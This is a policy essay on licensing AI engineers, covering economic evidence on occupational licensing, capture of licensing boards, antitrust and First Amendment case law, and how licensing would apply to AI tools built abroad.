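About one in five employed Americans aged 16 to 64 holds an occupational licence. States issue most of these licences, so a job may require one in Arizona but not in New Mexico. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used these differences to estimate the effects of licensing. Using a government survey that has asked workers about licences since 2015, they calculated the share of workers in each occupation who held a licence in each state. They then compared each occupation's wages, hours and employment in states where that share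 was unusually high with those in states where it was unusually low, allowing for general differences between states. The method assumes that it is more or less arbitrary which states license a given occupation.

They estimate that licensing an entire occupation raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. Total hours worked would therefore fall by about 27%.

Licensing could still be worthwhile if it improved the work enough. Kleiner and Soltas inferred the value of the work from what customers were willing to pay, without inspecting the work itself. Customers valued licensed work more, which offset 80% of the price increase. Workers' higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of their extra training. Overall, licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore most of the loss.

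Many workers support licensing even though workers lose from it. Kleiner and Soltas point out that when a law admits existing workers without the new training, only later entrants bear the burden of that training. The first AI licence holders could be exempt in the same way, which is a reason to be careful about taking their advice on how hard the examination should be for later applicants.

These estimates come from occupations that some states license and others don't, such as opticians, dental assistants and security guards. Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolated to such occupations, they found that licensing probably raises customers' willingness to pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile. For occupations that no state licenses, such as waiters, the extrapolated effect was zero. No state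 licenses AI engineers either, but their work is comparable in difficulty to doctors' work, so the extrapolation can't establish whether licensing them would be worthwhile.

The study also assumes that licensed work affects only the worker and the customer. Its own example of an exception is a careless builder who injures a passer-by. Much of the case for licensing AI engineers concerns people like the passer-by, such as patients who did not choose their hospital's stroke detector. The 12% loss therefore leaves out the main benefit that supporters expect.

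Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, compared state licensing laws with census survey data on engineers' pay and hours and found small, often statistically insignificant effects. They suggest that the regulation of engineers is too diffuse to have much influence, which makes sense when so many engineers are exempt. An AI licence with the same exemptions would probably cost little too, but only because it would change very little. A compulsory licence could cost much more.

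Sharma accepts that some licensing rules are absurd. Cosmetologists, for instance, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she agrees with the view that there is too little evidence against licensing in general to justify deregulation. Kleiner and Soltas have supplied much of that evidence for occupations like dental assistants. Her stronger argument is that even harsh critics accept licensing where customers cannot judge quality for themselves.

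### Boards run by the people they license

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has studied the boards that write and enforce these rules. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), she examined 1,790 state licensing boards and found that the law required 85% of them to draw a majority of their members from the profession they license. She then spent years attending board meetings for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), in which she argues that boards are too strict with people trying to enter a profession and too forgiving of colleagues who behave badly.

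A licensing board can favor existing engineers over applicants even if its members aren't greedy. An engineer on an AI board might sincerely believe that requiring a longer degree makes the public safer. She would meet the colleague facing suspension, whom she might know from an earlier job, but never the self-taught programmer who gave up on applying.

Engineers and other technical professionals reply that reformers shouldn't treat them like barbers. The Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing, whose members include NCEES, argues that complex work with serious consequences for the public needs rigorous licensing. The alliance has an obvious interest in licensing because it speaks for organisations that write the exams, issue the licences or represent licence holders. Its argument is still plausible, and the extrapolation by Kleiner and Soltas gives it some support. But complexity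 also makes a self-serving rule harder to spot. Few people could say whether an AI engineer needs a course in measure theory, though almost anyone can see that a hair braider doesn't need a year of college.

The US Supreme Court considered the conduct of a self-interested board in 2015, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. Salons and shopping-centre kiosks had begun whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, where six of the eight members were practising dentists. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few were about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

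When the FTC accused North Carolina's dental board of breaking competition law, the board claimed immunity as a state agency. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market. Engineers hold five of the nine seats on the Texas engineering board, so a state AI board with a similar makeup would probably need this supervision to be immune.

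Sharma relies on the dental ruling as a safeguard. She also wants closer government supervision and enough lay members to stop practising engineers from controlling the board. These proposals are sensible, but the dental ruling concerned an immunity that belongs to states, and her board would be federal. Competition law generally does not apply to federal agencies, as the Supreme Court held for the Postal Service in 2004. Making the board federal could therefore remove the safeguard she relies on, unless Congress wrote a replacement into the statute.

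The supervisor she proposes would also need to understand AI, although she argues that governments lack that expertise. The lack of expertise is less of a problem for entry rules than for technical standards. Even an official who doesn't know how to train a model can ask why someone who has passed the examination must also have an accredited degree. That official would find it much harder to veto a bad rule on how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

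A profession can also use political influence to lower its standards. Sharma describes how American doctors, worried about lawsuits, turned to state legislatures. Some legislatures capped damages. Others wrote practice guidelines into statutes, and patients could not challenge these guidelines as inadequate even though they went out of date. AI companies and their engineers might similarly ask for a law that made passing a particular safety test a complete defence, which would remain in force even if the test became useless within a year.

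### Whether big companies would gain

Sharma argues that personal licences would weaken the largest AI companies. If the government licenses companies or models, she says, engineers have to work for the big firms that can get approval. An engineer with a personal licence could leave and start a competitor.

The opposite could also happen. If licensing made engineers scarce, they would tend to go to the firms that could pay most. Suppose every company selling medical AI had to employ a licensed signer at $600,000 a year, including insurance. That would be 20% of the budget for a start-up spending $3 million a year, but only 0.02% for a company spending $3 billion. Sharma cites research warning that expensive rules for companies can entrench the dominant ones, and the warning also applies to expensive rules about whom a company must hire.

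The cost to start-ups would depend heavily on how the licence is designed. Under Sharma's scheme, all the engineers building a start-up's product might need licences. If the law required only one signature, from an AI Architect as NiFhaolain and colleagues propose, several start-ups could share an outside Architect, much as small builders hire a consulting structural engineer. This would cost less, though an Architect with many clients might check each product less carefully.

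An engineer who left a frontier company with a licence and a good reputation would still need an enormous number of chips to compete with it. Portable licences might therefore lead to more companies making medical tools, and more competition among them, but not many more developers of frontier models.

Sharma also hopes that licensed engineers would share research between companies and so reduce the dominance of the biggest firms. She compares them to the plant breeders behind the Open Source Seed Initiative, who offer seeds free of the patents that large seed companies use. However, those breeders did not need a licensing law to cooperate.

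### Code, models and free speech

Some of what AI engineers do is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor sued because he wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers computer source code. The protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

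Licensing also raises the question of whether a state can require a qualification before someone speaks. This has been tested in two North Carolina cases. In one, the state's engineering board sent letters to Wayne Nutt, a retired engineer without a licence, ordering him to stop giving opinions about engineering in public. A federal district judge held that this violated the First Amendment, and the board did not appeal, according to the Institute for Justice's *Victory for North Carolina Engineer in First Amendment Case* (2024). The institute, a law firm that campaigns against many licensing rules, represented Nutt.

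According to the opinion published by FindLaw, the board had told the court that it objected to the engineering work behind Nutt's expert reports and did not want to stop expert testimony. An AI board would need to make a similar distinction. Anyone should be free to write that a stroke detector is dangerous, but testing the detector for a hospital that will rely on the result looks much more like professional practice.

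Four months after the deadline passed in Nutt's case, the same board won a case on different facts. Michael Jones, a drone photographer, wanted to sell aerial maps without a surveyor's licence. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against him in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter* (2024). Fortune (2024) described the case as part of an emerging conflict between new technology and a hands-on profession. According to the Institute for Justice's *Petition for Rehearing* (2026), written for Jones, he could lawfully sell a photograph of a customer's land, but adding a scale bar to the corner turned it into unlicensed surveying. To get a licence, he would have had to work under a surveyor for nine years.

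The Fourth Circuit treated the surveying law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. It considered whether the speech had economic, legal, safety or health consequences, whether it took place in a traditionally public space, and whether the state was trying to silence unpopular views. It then upheld the law under a "more relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny", as quoted by Carolina Journal.

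The most important recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law against conversion therapy. The law let counsellors support a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity but not try to change it. Chiles treated clients only by talking with them, and the justices held by eight votes to one that the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough as it applied to her. They sent the case back without striking down the whole law.

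Colorado had argued that it was regulating treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental. The majority replied that a restriction on speech is incidental only if the speech is closely tied to separate illegal conduct, or if the law applies for reasons unrelated to what the speaker is communicating. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, can apply to someone burning a flag. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought states should keep their long-established power to regulate medical care even when a treatment consists of words.

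The decision leaves ordinary entry requirements fairly safe, because the U.S. Supreme Court noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. A state could probably still require engineers to pass an examination before approving a stroke detector for use on patients. It would take a much greater legal risk by dictating which views licensed engineers may express or their models may output.

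Some of Sharma's ethical standards might cross this line, such as her objection to training a chatbot on 8chan. If a board punished an engineer because the chatbot produced bigoted text, the engineer could argue that the state was penalising a viewpoint. A rule against training any chatbot on data that nobody had screened for private information would be easier to defend, since it would apply regardless of the views in the chatbot's output.

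Sharma's tribunal, which could punish engineers without an injured plaintiff, might also conflict with free speech protections. In *Chiles*, the majority contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, where the need to prove an injury leaves more room for free speech. That reasoning might protect an engineer who publishes advice that the board considers unsound, but it shouldn't protect one who lies about a test, because fraud has never had much protection.

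The law remains unsettled. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting professional speech without favouring a viewpoint would be a harder case. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect laws well beyond conversion therapy. Yet three weeks after that decision, on 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's case and a similar one from the Ninth Circuit. Jones's lawyers asked it to reconsider, and the request was still pending in mid-June, according to MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026). The firm interprets the April refusal as reluctance to apply the First Amendment to licensing laws. That may be right, but the Supreme Court declines most cases, and a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision.

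The appeals courts use different tests. In 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, told a trial court to apply ordinary intermediate scrutiny to the state's ban on unlicensed legal practice, as the Institute for Justice points out. So an AI licence might be upheld in North Carolina but face a harder test in New York.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is the hardest case. A developer could argue that weights are information, like code, and that researchers study them. A state could reply that people mostly download weights to run them, and that its rule concerns what the model can do. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, the danger to public safety would help the state's case, but posting the weights online for anyone to download would probably help the developer's. Courts would be more likely to uphold a ban on releasing models that fail a specified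 safety test than a rule that only licensed people may publish models.

Requiring a warning label would restrict speech less than a ban. Jones had offered to put a disclaimer on his maps, and his lawyers say the appeals court came close to admitting that this might be enough under a stricter test. A law could likewise require developers to state that no licensed engineer had reviewed a model. This would help a hospital choosing a tool, but not the victim of someone who downloaded a model to commit a crime.

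### A model built abroad

State-by-state licensing, as in engineering, would work poorly for AI. A stroke detector sold nationwide might need approval from dozens of state boards unless the boards accepted one another's licences. Sharma prefers a federal licence because AI crosses state borders easily. Congress could create one, as it has for airline pilots, and bar states from adding their own. Even a federal licence would run into difficulties when AI crosses national borders.

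Suppose a hospital in Ohio wants to use a stroke detector that 20 engineers at a South Korean company spent a year building. The engineers started with a general-purpose model that a company in a third country had put online for anyone to download.

If American law licensed only people who did AI engineering in the United States, a South Korean company's 20 engineers working in South Korea would not need licences. An American competitor with 20 engineers, each paid $200,000, would spend $4 million a year on their wages. If licensing raised those wages by 15%, as Kleiner and Soltas estimate for other occupations, the American company would pay another $600,000 a year, while the South Korean company's costs stayed the same. The American company could avoid the extra cost by opening an office in Seoul or hiring remote staff in Canada, in which case the law would move the work abroad without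 making it safer.

It would be better to require a licensed engineer's signature before anyone sells the tool to an American hospital, because both companies would then face the same rule. A state could probably do this without waiting for Congress. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states. Congress could still override such a law, as the Senate's draft AI bill would.

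The South Korean company might respond by hiring a licensed engineer in Ohio to review the tool. If its 20 engineers each spent 2,000 hours on the tool, a 200-hour review would equal 0.5% of their combined 40,000 hours, which would hardly count as responsible charge. The Ohio engineer could honestly sign for tests she had run on the hospital's scans, but not for how a team in Seoul had labelled its data. She would know even less about the general-purpose model, whose developer has no contract with her and may not have published its training data.

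The law could let her sign only for the tool's use at that hospital and require the seller to provide records of how it built the tool. Foreign engineers could also apply for American licences and sign for their own stages of the work, though an American board would still struggle to investigate them.

If the South Korean company gives the tool away and the hospital's staff download it, a rule about sales would not apply, so the signature would have to be a condition of using the tool on patients. This is practical because regulators already know where the hospitals are and can inspect them. It also carries less constitutional risk than a rule about publishing, since diagnosing a patient is clearly conduct rather than speech. New York's licensing bill would instead regulate the platform that hosts the code, but removing a file from the platform does not recall the copies people have already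 downloaded.

None of these rules would do much to stop someone who downloads the general-purpose model to attack a hospital's computers, because the attacker doesn't need a contract, a regulator's approval or an engineer's signature. The professional ban on open release that Sharma envisions could stop an American company from releasing a model if its engineers obeyed, but an engineer in a country without such a profession could still publish a similar one, and Americans could download it the same day.
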